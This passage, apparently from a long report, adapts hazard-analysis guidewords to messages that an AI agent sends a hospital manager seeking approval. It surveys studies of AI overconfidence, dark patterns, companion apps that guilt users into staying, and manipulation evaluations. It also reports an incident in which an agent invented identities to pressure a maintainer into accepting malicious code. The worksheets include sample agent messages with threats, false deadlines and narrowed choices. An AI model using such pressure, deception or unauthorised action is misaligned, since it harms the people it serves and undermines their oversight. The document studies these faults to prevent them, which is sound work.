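In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence. Longer explanations raised it but didn't help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. An analyst should therefore count length as part of expressed confidence, even when the extra sentences contain no words like "certainly".

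The researchers also simulated a remedy by selecting the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because most lacked the expertise to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. The hospital manager is in a better position because she can wait without knowing anything about databases.

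These models are old, and their internal probabilities are only a proxy for the confidence the evidence warrants, because a model can assign a high probability to a claim without good evidence for it.

### How confident newer models sound

The study closest to the case of an agent asking for approval is *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). AI agents attempted 100 software repairs, then a second agent built on the same model reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. All three models tested were far too confident.

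Two other studies tested different skills. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a model's stated chances of settling open mathematical conjectures with its results on 87 of them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tests models on naming the author of a text.

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair software | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
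| Repair software | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Repair software | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Settle a conjecture | A frontier model | 62% | 10% |
| Name an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Name an author | Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% |
| Name an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% |
| Name an author | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% |

Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success on the software repairs at 99 per cent on average. Given the hospital's costs, a manager who believed that figure would approve every repair. If only 22 per cent of the repairs worked, she would lose an average of 15.6 hours per approval.

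Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before it gave an estimate. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line repair an 85 per cent chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the repair 25 per cent, and the repair did fail. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so the model became less confident but no better at telling them apart. The differences for the other two models looked more useful but were not statistically significant.

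Those studies asked models for a number, which users seldom do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined the wording that five open-weight models used unprompted. The researchers asked 142 factual questions in a clear form and again with a crucial detail missing, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the clear questions.

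Across both forms, 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7 against 11.1 per cent), but the wording was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong, with a discrimination score of 0.56. Most wrong answers were plain statements, and only 2.1 per cent used emphatic words such as "definitely". An analyst who searched only for emphatic words would therefore miss nearly all the overconfidence.

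Coding the hedges took some judgement. The two raters agreed only moderately at first. They then reread the definitions and scored the hedges again, and this time they agreed completely.

Some recent models show too little confidence. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own programming, typically by more than 10 percentage points. It gave itself 86 per cent on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 reported at least 90 per cent confidence in only 1.9 per cent of its runs and was right in all of those. Gemini 3 Flash reported such confidence in 89.1 per cent of its runs and was right in 84.9 per cent of those.

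"I am 90 per cent sure" therefore means different things from different models. To interpret the figure, an analyst needs that model's track record on that kind of task. A manager who has just changed suppliers may misread the new agent's figures by applying what she learned from the old one.

### Summaries that claim too much

A message can also express too much confidence without stating a probability, by extending a result beyond the cases tested. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes. The last column applies each change to the hospital.

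| Change | What the summary does | Overstated version of "188 of 200 test imports passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Generic claim | Drops the numbers and describes a whole category | "Patient records import successfully" |
| Present tense | Turns a past result into a standing fact | "The import tool works" |
| Call to action | Turns a finding into a recommendation | "The hospital should switch" |

One original study reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in certain young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease.

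Such broadening made overgeneral conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by three widely used models than in the original abstracts. The odds of a broad conclusion were also nearly five times as high in summaries by language models as in expert summaries of the same medical articles. Claude models showed no significant difference from the original abstracts. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary, so a developer cannot assume that asking for accuracy will solve the problem.

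Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true. Some were probably harmless, as changes of tense often are, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Their categories are still useful to an analyst, especially because the broadened claims often contained words such as "suggests" or "may". For example, "The tests suggest that patient records import successfully" sounds cautious but leaves out the failures with children's records.

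### Hedging as a fault

Hedging can also hide a firm finding. The agent knows that 12 children's records failed, so "There may have been some issues" expresses less certainty than the log supports. Underconfidence about bad news is dangerous because it makes the manager more confident that the switch is safe. The analyst should therefore apply TOO UNSURE to warnings as well as forecasts, and should not assume that cautious wording leads to a cautious decision.

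Hedges can also protect the speaker. An agent that ends every report with "Results may vary, so please verify with IT" can claim, whatever happens, that it warned the manager, but she can't tell from that sentence which result to verify. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that warnings about AI error made people trust language models less as sources of health information. The warnings did not significantly change people's confidence in deciding when to rely on the models.

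A hedge such as "perhaps" is more useful if it appears where the doubt is. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI partner had placed the right piece in a puzzle. With generic messages, they rated right and wrong moves as equally likely to be correct. With hedged messages, they rated right moves 27.7 points higher than wrong ones on a 100-point scale, but the difference was only 8.8 points when the model supplied its own hedges.

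### Whether "likely" means anything definite

One objection to both guidewords is that most messages express confidence in words such as "likely", which have no fixed numerical value. A table in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) gives the median probability that people attach to each phrase. The median is 70 per cent for "likely" and 90 for "highly likely", with spreads of roughly 11 and 8 points. For "almost certain" it is 95 per cent, which is the manager's threshold, so if the agent wrote that the fix was almost certain to work, some managers would approve and others would wait.

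Words for probability may also imply advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey implicit recommendations more clearly than they convey probability, while numbers do the opposite. "The fix is likely to work" sounds like advice to go ahead, and "There is some doubt about the fix" sounds like advice to wait, although both could describe an 85 per cent chance.

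According to Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, nearly all intelligence agencies adopted standard phrases for probability after the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 Iraq war. But readers have to know what the phrases officially mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. With no guidance, the participants' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 per cent on average. Putting the official range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66 per cent. A pop-up note or a link to a table helped much less.

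Other researchers want models to choose their hedges better. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a training method that samples a model's answers repeatedly, estimates its confidence in each claim and adds a matching hedge. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its internal confidence and 1 is a perfect match. Even a perfect match would not make a claim warranted, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would state it without a hedge.

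The simplest repair for the hospital agent is to give the evidence with the forecast: "The fix will probably work (17 of the last 20 similar fixes did)." The manager can then compare the success rate with her threshold and see that it rests on only 20 cases, whereas "85 per cent" alone would look more exact than it is.

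## Guidewords for urgency, emotion and other pressure

A message can be accurate and leave the reader as confident as she should be, yet still pressure her into a decision. Suppose the hospital agent reports the 12 failures prominently, admits that it doesn't know the cause, and adds, "The IT team has given up four evenings for this and will be very upset if you say no." If this is true, the sentence satisfies all of Grice's maxims, as the threat to tell the director could. But it makes refusing unpleasant for a reason unrelated to whether the children's records will import.

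The working list has five guidewords for pressure: TOO URGENT, TOO OFTEN, TOO EMOTIVE, COSTLY TO REFUSE and CHOICE NARROWED. Philosophers who write about manipulation can help an analyst choose these guidewords, since they study what makes an influence on someone's decision illegitimate.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys philosophers' accounts of manipulation. It begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has already tried giving her reasons. Irving might now make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, warn that her friends will reject her, or sulk until she gives in. People often call all of these manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common. Most accounts belong to one of three families, and each family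 would produce a different list of guidewords.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would rule out almost everything on the list, since none of Irving's tactics stops Tonya from thinking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a weaker version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the victim isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. An analyst who took this view would add a guideword for framing, which would otherwise fall under OTHER. For example, an operation seems to attract more patients when the surgeon quotes a 90 per cent survival rate than a 10 per cent death rate. The analyst would also have to drop nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, because they are hard not to notice.

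Other philosophers treat manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind. Deception is the special case in which that state is a false belief. In a 1996 paper, Noggle counted a belief as faulty if it is false, attention as faulty if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion as faulty if it does not suit the situation. This account supports TOO EMOTIVE, and also TOO URGENT when the deadline is invented. It would remove TOO OFTEN and COSTLY TO REFUSE, because someone who gives in to nagging or a threat need not be mistaken about anything.

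Those two guidewords fit the view that manipulation is a form of pressure somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. This view would not count a false deadline that the agent mentions calmly as manipulation, since that is purely a trick. However, most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

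Philosophers are reluctant to define manipulation simply as either trickery or pressure, because that definition doesn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle's explanation is that both work by inducing a mistake, which in the case of pressure is acting against one's own better judgement. An analyst can leave the question open, since a hazard list may contain different kinds of hazards. The list should also cover coercion, which many philosophers separate from manipulation, because a threat too strong to count as manipulation can still harm the hospital.

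### The five guidewords

| Guideword | Meaning | Question |
|---|---|---|
| TOO URGENT | The reader will probably think that she has less time, or that delay will do more harm, than the evidence shows | What will actually happen if she waits? |
| TOO OFTEN | The agent repeats a request although nothing relevant has changed | What is new since the last message? |
| TOO EMOTIVE | The message arouses a feeling that is too strong for the facts or has no bearing on the decision | What will she feel, and do the facts call for it? |
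| COSTLY TO REFUSE | The sender attaches a penalty to refusal or delay that is no reason to agree | What will happen to her if she says no, and who will make it happen? |
| CHOICE NARROWED | The sender hides, removes or obstructs an option that should stay open | Which of her options are missing or harder to take? |

As with the earlier guidewords, each fault has a similar but legitimate form. The example of a real deadline assumes that the licence for the old database really ends at midnight.

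| Guideword | Faulty message to the manager | Nearest legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| TOO URGENT | "Please approve by six, or we will miss tonight's slot." | "Please decide by midnight. The licence for the old database ends then, and clinics will lose access." |
| TOO OFTEN | The agent asks for approval every ten minutes | The agent asks again after a technician has repaired the software and repeated the tests |
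| TOO EMOTIVE | "The IT team will be heartbroken if you say no." | "If an appointment vanishes, a child could miss treatment." |
| COSTLY TO REFUSE | "If you do not approve tonight, I will tell the director that you held up the project." | "Waiting takes up one hour of staff time." |
| CHOICE NARROWED | "Shall I make the switch at eight or at ten?" | "The switch has to be in the evening, because clinics use the database all day." |

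She will miss tonight's slot if she doesn't approve by six, so the faulty deadline is literally true, but it misleads her because there is another slot tomorrow.

Analysts must also accept a warranted alarm. Suppose the switch is already under way and the agent writes, "Stop the import now. It is deleting children's appointments." This message is acceptable because every minute of delay does harm, the fear suits the situation, and no other option is worth her time. A careless analyst might still object to it under three guidewords, because it is urgent and frightening and suggests only one course of action. Analysts who objected to an urgent tone in itself would encourage developers to build agents that report emergencies too mildly. The list has no guideword for too little urgency, but PART ONLY covers an agent that leaves out a real deadline, and BURIED covers one that doesn't mention it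 until page five.

For COSTLY TO REFUSE, it helps to ask whether refusing would have the same consequence if the agent had no interest in the answer. Refusing would still take an hour of staff time, but it would not lead to a complaint to the director. The case is harder if the hospital requires the agent to tell the director about every postponement. The manager would probably want to know this, so the agent should be able to mention it, as long as it doesn't present a routine log entry as a personal failing.

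CHOICE NARROWED differs from PART ONLY because "at eight or at ten" need not omit any test result. The question presupposes that she will approve tonight. An agent could also narrow her choice without writing anything, for instance by cancelling the test server so that she can't ask for more tests. Noggle retells a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has changed her situation without giving her a false belief. The analyst therefore has to examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

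Pressure can be just as damaging as overconfidence. In the earlier decision about the technician's fix, a failed switch would use up 20 hours and waiting would use up 1, so the manager should approve only if she is more than 95 per cent sure. In general, that threshold is

1 − *w*/*f*,

where *w* is the cost of waiting and *f* is the cost of a failure. Overconfidence raises her estimate that the fix will work, while pressure lowers the threshold. If a false deadline makes her think that waiting would use up 5 hours, the threshold falls to 75 per cent. She will then approve at the warranted 85 per cent, although she ought to wait. A threat that she would give 4 hours' work to avoid has exactly the same effect, because it adds 4 hours to the 1 she would lose anyway. The difference is that she is wrong about the cost of the deadline but right about the cost of the threat, because the agent will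 carry it out. An analyst who checked only her beliefs would miss the threat.

### When the hazard is in the sequence

Repeated reminders can create pressure even when nothing is wrong with any single one. Suppose the agent asks "Have you decided about the switch?" every ten minutes, and each interruption takes five minutes of the manager's time. One more reminder would hardly affect her decision. But if she expects the reminders to continue for six hours unless she approves, all 36 would take 3 hours. This brings the total loss from waiting to 4 hours, so the threshold falls to 80 per cent and she has a reason to approve at 85 per cent. An analyst who examined each reminder separately would miss this pressure, because each question is polite and accurate.

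This is where STPA's types for timing and duration are useful. The analyst can treat the whole series of reminders as one control action that starts with the first request and should end when the manager answers. The types then suggest several separate hazards:

- The agent continues too long if it goes on asking after she has postponed the switch.
- It stops too soon if it mentions the midnight deadline once in the morning and never again.
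- It acts in the wrong order if it asks for approval before it sends the test results.
- It acts at the wrong time if it saves the request for the moment when she is leaving.

An analyst who uses only the guideword TOO OFTEN might set a maximum number of messages. With STPA, the analyst also asks what should make the agent stop and must state the context, which leads to a more exact entry, such as "the agent asks for approval again after the manager has postponed the switch, although no test result has changed". To find such cases, the analyst needs the full record of the conversation, including any emails and phone notifications.

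### From shopping sites to chatbots

Website designers used many of these tactics before chatbots did. Researchers call them dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users against their own intentions, often for profit. One example is "confirm-shaming", in which the button for declining an offer is labelled something like "No, I like paying full price". The hospital agent could do the same by offering the manager two buttons, "Approve" and "No, I don't mind holding everyone up".

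The best-known catalogue comes from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), which examined 11,286 English-language shopping sites. According to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022), the study found 1,818 dark patterns of seven types on 1,254 sites (about 11 per cent). Researchers can collect and classify such designs because a button has the same label for every customer until somebody changes it, whereas a chatbot composes a new sentence for each user.

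Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, adapted the idea to language models. They wrote 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the 14 judged all 9,240 replies, including their own. On average, 48 per cent of replies contained the pattern being tested. The most common was "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it, at 79 per cent. "User retention", or fostering a sense of friendship with the user, followed at 77 per cent, and sycophancy was the rarest at 13 per cent.

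The low figure for sycophancy depends on a narrow test. Kran and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic if it is even slightly dishonest in a way that reinforces the user's "echo chamber", and their prompts ask the model to agree with conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. In one, a user says there is growing evidence that the Earth is flat. Few models agreed with that, but models might still agree with a manager who says she is sure the new database is ready. The judging models also differed in how well they matched human annotators on sycophancy, scoring between 0.27 and 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

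Sycophancy does not need its own guideword, because it is a tendency in the agent that can produce several faults. If the agent agrees that the children's records are safe, the analyst can record FALSE. If it praises her preparation and leaves out the failures, the entry is PART ONLY.

The figure for user retention has the opposite problem. The prompts in this category are written as requests for friendship. In one, for example, a user who has had a terrible day says that she could really use a friend. A kind reply could easily count as a dark pattern, although it may be just what she needs. DarkBench is also of little use for studying other kinds of pressure. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover nagging or confirm-shaming, and none of its six categories concerns deadlines or threats. The 14 models it tested are also now old.

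### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The evidence of pressure is better for companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner and earn more if people keep talking to it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companions respond when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the companion's reply.

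On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, which lowers the average across all six to about 31 per cent. This suggests that companion apps do not inevitably produce manipulative replies.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The table combines the results of both experiments. The guidewords are approximate, and the neutral reply was worded differently in the second experiment.

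| Reply to the goodbye | Nearest guideword | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | None | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | PART ONLY | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm and forbids her to go | CHOICE NARROWED | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | COSTLY TO REFUSE | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
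| "You're leaving already?" | TOO EMOTIVE | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | TOO EMOTIVE | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did, but not because they enjoyed it. The promise of one more thing kept them talking by making them curious. Anger also led people to send more messages, apparently to correct or scold the companion. Guilt had no detectable effect, though participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Many were being polite. De Freitas and colleagues classified 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 42.8 per cent of participants had replied courteously and 75.4 per cent had said again that they wanted to leave. Even among those whom Jessie had pretended to grab by the arm, 43.5 per cent were courteous. People evidently feel somewhat awkward about refusing a machine, and an agent can exploit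 that without threatening anyone.

The pressure guidewords fit the most effective tactic worst, because "One more thing" contains no threat, deadline or strong emotion. PART ONLY is the closest fit, because Jessie holds something back. The hospital agent might write, "Before you go, there is something you should know about the children's records." The repair is to state the fact straight away. People who read Jessie's reply were no more likely to say they would quit the app than those who read the neutral farewell, although they rated it as more manipulative. A developer who waited for users to leave in protest would probably miss the problem.

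These effects are small in absolute terms. Even after the most effective reply, people stayed for about a minute and a half, and some of the extra messages must have come from people asking what the one thing was. Talking to a chatbot for another minute is also a much less serious decision than approving a database. The experiments show that pressure at a well-chosen moment changes behaviour, but not that it would change the manager's mind.

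### Newer evaluations of manipulation

Google DeepMind researchers tested decisions with slightly higher stakes in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They took eight manipulative cues from the framework in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which examines how AI systems persuade people and the harm that results. The table gives an invented hospital version of each cue.

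| Cue | Hospital version | Nearest guideword |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency or scarcity | "There may never be another slot" | TOO URGENT |
| Appeal to guilt | "After all that the team has done for you" | TOO EMOTIVE |
| Appeal to fear | "The old database could collapse at any moment" | TOO EMOTIVE |
| Pressure to conform | "Your colleagues will think you are being difficult" | COSTLY TO REFUSE |
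| False promise | "I can restore any lost record in seconds" | FALSE |
| Doubt about her own perception | "You must have misread the log" | FALSE or TOO UNSURE |
| Doubt about her surroundings | "You can't trust what IT tells you" | TOO UNSURE |
| Othering and maligning | "Only lazy people object to this" | OTHER |

None of the cues corresponds to TOO OFTEN or CHOICE NARROWED. Repetition would also be hard to see in the results because they give the share of individual replies that contain a cue.

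The nine experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them then read a one-sided set of information cards, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. One version of its instructions called for manipulative cues, and the other contained only the goal and a rule against deceiving anyone. Afterwards, participants stated their view again and could act on it, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

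The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the model that did the counting. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. An agent whose developers want approvals may therefore pressure people without being told to.

More cues did not reliably mean more influence. On policy questions, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant moving towards Gemini's position, while maligning others and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were associated with more persuasion. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may, for example, have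 appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

TOO EMOTIVE is still worth keeping despite this result. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of subverting someone's ability to decide for herself from the harm of the outcome. A guideword is better suited to the first because it finds attempts at subversion in the text. To learn whether the attempts succeed, developers need experiments with people. These should preferably take place in the setting where the agent will be used, because Gemini was most persuasive about investments and least about supplements, and the results from India differed from those in the other two countries.

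A case outside the laboratory came to light in August 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. In all, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

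Like the hospital manager, the maintainer was a person whose approval an agent needed to reach its goal. MISATTRIBUTED applies to the false identities. The pressure may again be visible only across several messages, since a comment from one stranger can look harmless even if the same comment from three looks like a consensus. AISI warns against reading too much into the incident. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge appear impossible, and it isn't clear how far the agent thought it was in a fictional test.

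### Telling a fair emotional appeal from an unfair one

TOO EMOTIVE is the most open to dispute of the five guidewords, because emotional appeals are often legitimate. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even if smokers learn nothing new from them. Asking "How would you feel if he did that to you?" appeals to feeling, but it is also an ordinary part of moral argument. The manager should be worried about the children's appointments, and an agent that reported the danger too calmly might leave her less able to judge it.

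The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several tests for manipulation that philosophers have proposed, some of which depend on what the persuader thinks. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator offers reasons that he knows to be bad as if they were good. Keith Dowding's conditions for fair persuasion rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share. These tests are sensible for a politician but work badly for an AI agent. If the agent has no emotions, Dowding's condition would forbid even the warning that a child could miss treatment.

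Michael Klenk's test is easier to apply. He says manipulators don't care whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. An agent could meet this description if its training rewarded approvals and nobody checked how it obtained them. The test would help an analyst explain why a fault arose, but the analyst would still need a standard for the emotion itself to recognise the fault in a message.

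Noggle's 1996 standard, that an emotion should suit the situation, provides one. Anne Barnhill adds that manipulation typically makes people fall short of such standards in ways that are not in their own interest. The analyst can check first whether the feeling concerns something that matters to the decision, and then whether it is in proportion to the facts. "The IT team will be heartbroken" fails the first test, because the team's feelings don't affect whether the records will import. The warning about a child passes both. If the agent added a photograph of a sick child, the fear would still concern the right danger, but it might be out of proportion to it.

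Proportion is hard to judge because fear, unlike confidence, can't be expressed as a percentage and compared with the results. An analyst can partly check it by seeing whether the agent treats both sides alike. If the agent describes in detail how a child might suffer because the old database is slow, but reports the lost appointments as "12 exceptions", the analyst has good grounds for recording TOO EMOTIVE, even without knowing exactly how much emotion would have been right.

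## Working through a message with the list, and whether analysts agree

An analyst with the sixteen guidewords still needs a procedure for turning them into changes to the agent. Nobody appears to have published one for messages, so the steps below adapt those of a HAZOP study.

### From a message to a constraint

1. List the types of message that the agent sends, and choose one. The hospital agent has four: a test report, a request for approval, an answer to a question and a reminder.
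2. Write the intended message from the test log, before reading what the agent wrote.
3. Apply each guideword to the parameter it suits, and describe the deviation, if possible with a sentence that the agent might send.
4. Record a possible cause and the effect on the reader's decision.
5. Rate the severity of that effect.
6. Write a constraint, which is a rule for the agent's messages that somebody else can test.

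Many worksheets also have a column for likelihood. Guiochet, who applied guidewords to robots that work with people, says likelihood is usually too complex or impossible to estimate, but that an analysis always includes recommendations.

Suppose the agent drafts this request in a trial: "I would like to switch to the new appointment database tonight. In all, 188 of the 200 test imports passed. A faulty date format caused the failures. The IT team has given up four evenings for this. Please approve by six, or we will miss tonight's slot. Shall I make the switch at eight or at ten?"

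The worksheet below has seven of the sixteen rows. Severity is high if the fault alone could lead someone to approve an unsafe switch, and medium if it would probably take another fault as well. The rows for TOO OFTEN and OTHER concern how the agent might send the request, not its wording.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect on the decision | Severity | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
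| PART ONLY | The request omits that all 12 failures were children's records | The agent reports only totals | The manager expects about 6% of children's records to fail, not 15%, and approves | High | Give separate results for any group that fails more than twice as often as the rest |
| TOO SURE | "A faulty date format caused the failures" | The agent fills a gap in the log with a guess | She thinks that IT understands the problem | Medium | Describe a cause as suspected unless the log records it |
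| TOO URGENT | "By six, or we will miss tonight's slot" | Training rewarded quick approvals | She thinks that waiting costs more than an hour | Medium | Give the next available slot with every deadline |
| TOO EMOTIVE | "The IT team has given up four evenings" | The agent imitates persuasive writing | She approves to avoid disappointing the team | Medium | Leave staff's feelings and past efforts out of requests |
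| CHOICE NARROWED | "At eight or at ten?" | The agent's instructions mention only the time of the switch | She overlooks the option of postponing | Medium | List postponement, more tests and refusal alongside approval |
| TOO OFTEN | The agent repeats the request every ten minutes | No rule tells it when to stop | She approves to end the interruptions | Medium | Ask again only after a test result changes |
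| OTHER | The agent sends the request to her deputy, who knows nothing about the tests | It writes to whoever is online | He approves because he assumes that she has checked | High | Send requests only to the reader named in the intended message |

The deputy's row comes from Guiochet's guidewords for messages between people and robots. He applies them to the sender and recipient as well as the content, so his analysts consider whether a message could go to the wrong recipient, or to more or fewer recipients than intended. None of the eight parameters suggested earlier covers the recipient, so an analyst has to use OTHER or add a ninth parameter.

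The other nine rows belong in the worksheet even if they contain no fault. Under FALSE, for example, the analyst would write that both figures match the log. Guiochet's worksheet for a robot that helps patients stand up includes a case in which the robot wrongly detects that its battery is too low and does not start. The patient is confused, but the severity and the recommendation are both listed as "none". Keeping such a row shows later readers that somebody considered the case.

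Guiochet's analysts also list the assumptions they made, for experts to confirm. In the hospital example, most of these assumptions would be about the manager: that she has not seen the log, that she reads requests on her phone, and that she considers the adult records typical. She can confirm or correct them herself in a few minutes.

A constraint has to be specific enough to test. "Do not mislead the manager" is too vague, because two testers could disagree about whether a message complied. To test the constraint for PART ONLY, developers could give the agent 50 invented test logs in which one group of records does much worse than the others, then count how many of its requests identify that group. But a constraint can be too specific. An agent that obeyed "Always mention children's records" could still hide that every record from one clinic had failed.

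### How many prompts there are, and which to drop

Four message types and sixteen guidewords give 64 prompts. At five minutes each, they would take an analyst five hours and twenty minutes. If the analyst also considered three different readers, both when they have plenty of time and when they are in a hurry, the total would rise to 384 prompts and 32 hours.

An STPA grows in the same way. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

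Guiochet gives figures from three completed projects. In each, one analyst applied guidewords to every message between a robot and the people around it, and a colleague reviewed the results.

| Project | Messages | Deviations considered | Deviations that the analyst could interpret | Deviations that led to a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS (factory robot) | 91 | 1,397 | 589 | 274 |
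| MIRAS (walking aid) | 52 | 676 | 163 | 85 |
| SAPHARI (factory robot) | 122 | 2,196 | 87 | 36 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's time, so the numbers are manageable. But most of that work led to no recommendation, and in SAPHARI fewer than 2 per cent of the deviations led to one. The share of deviations that the analysts could interpret also varied, from 42 per cent in PHRIENDS to 4 per cent in SAPHARI, although both projects concerned a mobile factory robot with an arm. Some of this difference may come from the robots and their diagrams, and some may come from the analysts.

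For a language model, working in two passes makes more sense than the usual time-saving method of crossing out impossible combinations. That method works well for a scripted agent, but a language model can put a threat in a test report or an invented deadline in an answer to a question, so very few of the 64 combinations are impossible. In the first pass, the analyst spends about a minute on each prompt and marks those for which a plausible faulty message comes to mind. In the second, the analyst writes full rows for only the marked prompts. If 16 prompts are marked and each takes 15 minutes, the whole analysis takes about five hours.

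The analyst can save more time by starting with the request for approval, since it comes just before the decision, and by assuming the most vulnerable likely reader. The analyst needs to consider other readers only where they could change the result. For instance, the omission in the draft would not mislead the engineer who ran the tests, but the reminders might annoy her as much as they annoy the manager.

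A hazard analyst should keep a guideword for a rare fault if that fault could do serious harm. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) describe a competition to detect propaganda techniques automatically. They reduced a list of 18 techniques to 14 by merging rare ones and dropping deliberate vagueness, which was sensible for a competition because the competing programs had too few examples to learn from.

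### When every message passes but the series does not

Suppose the agent sends the manager three messages in one week. On Monday, before anyone has tested the children's records, it writes, "All 120 adult records have passed. The children's records are next." On Wednesday it writes, "The children's tests have finished, and the results are in the log." On Friday it asks whether she would like to switch tonight, postpone, run more tests or cancel.

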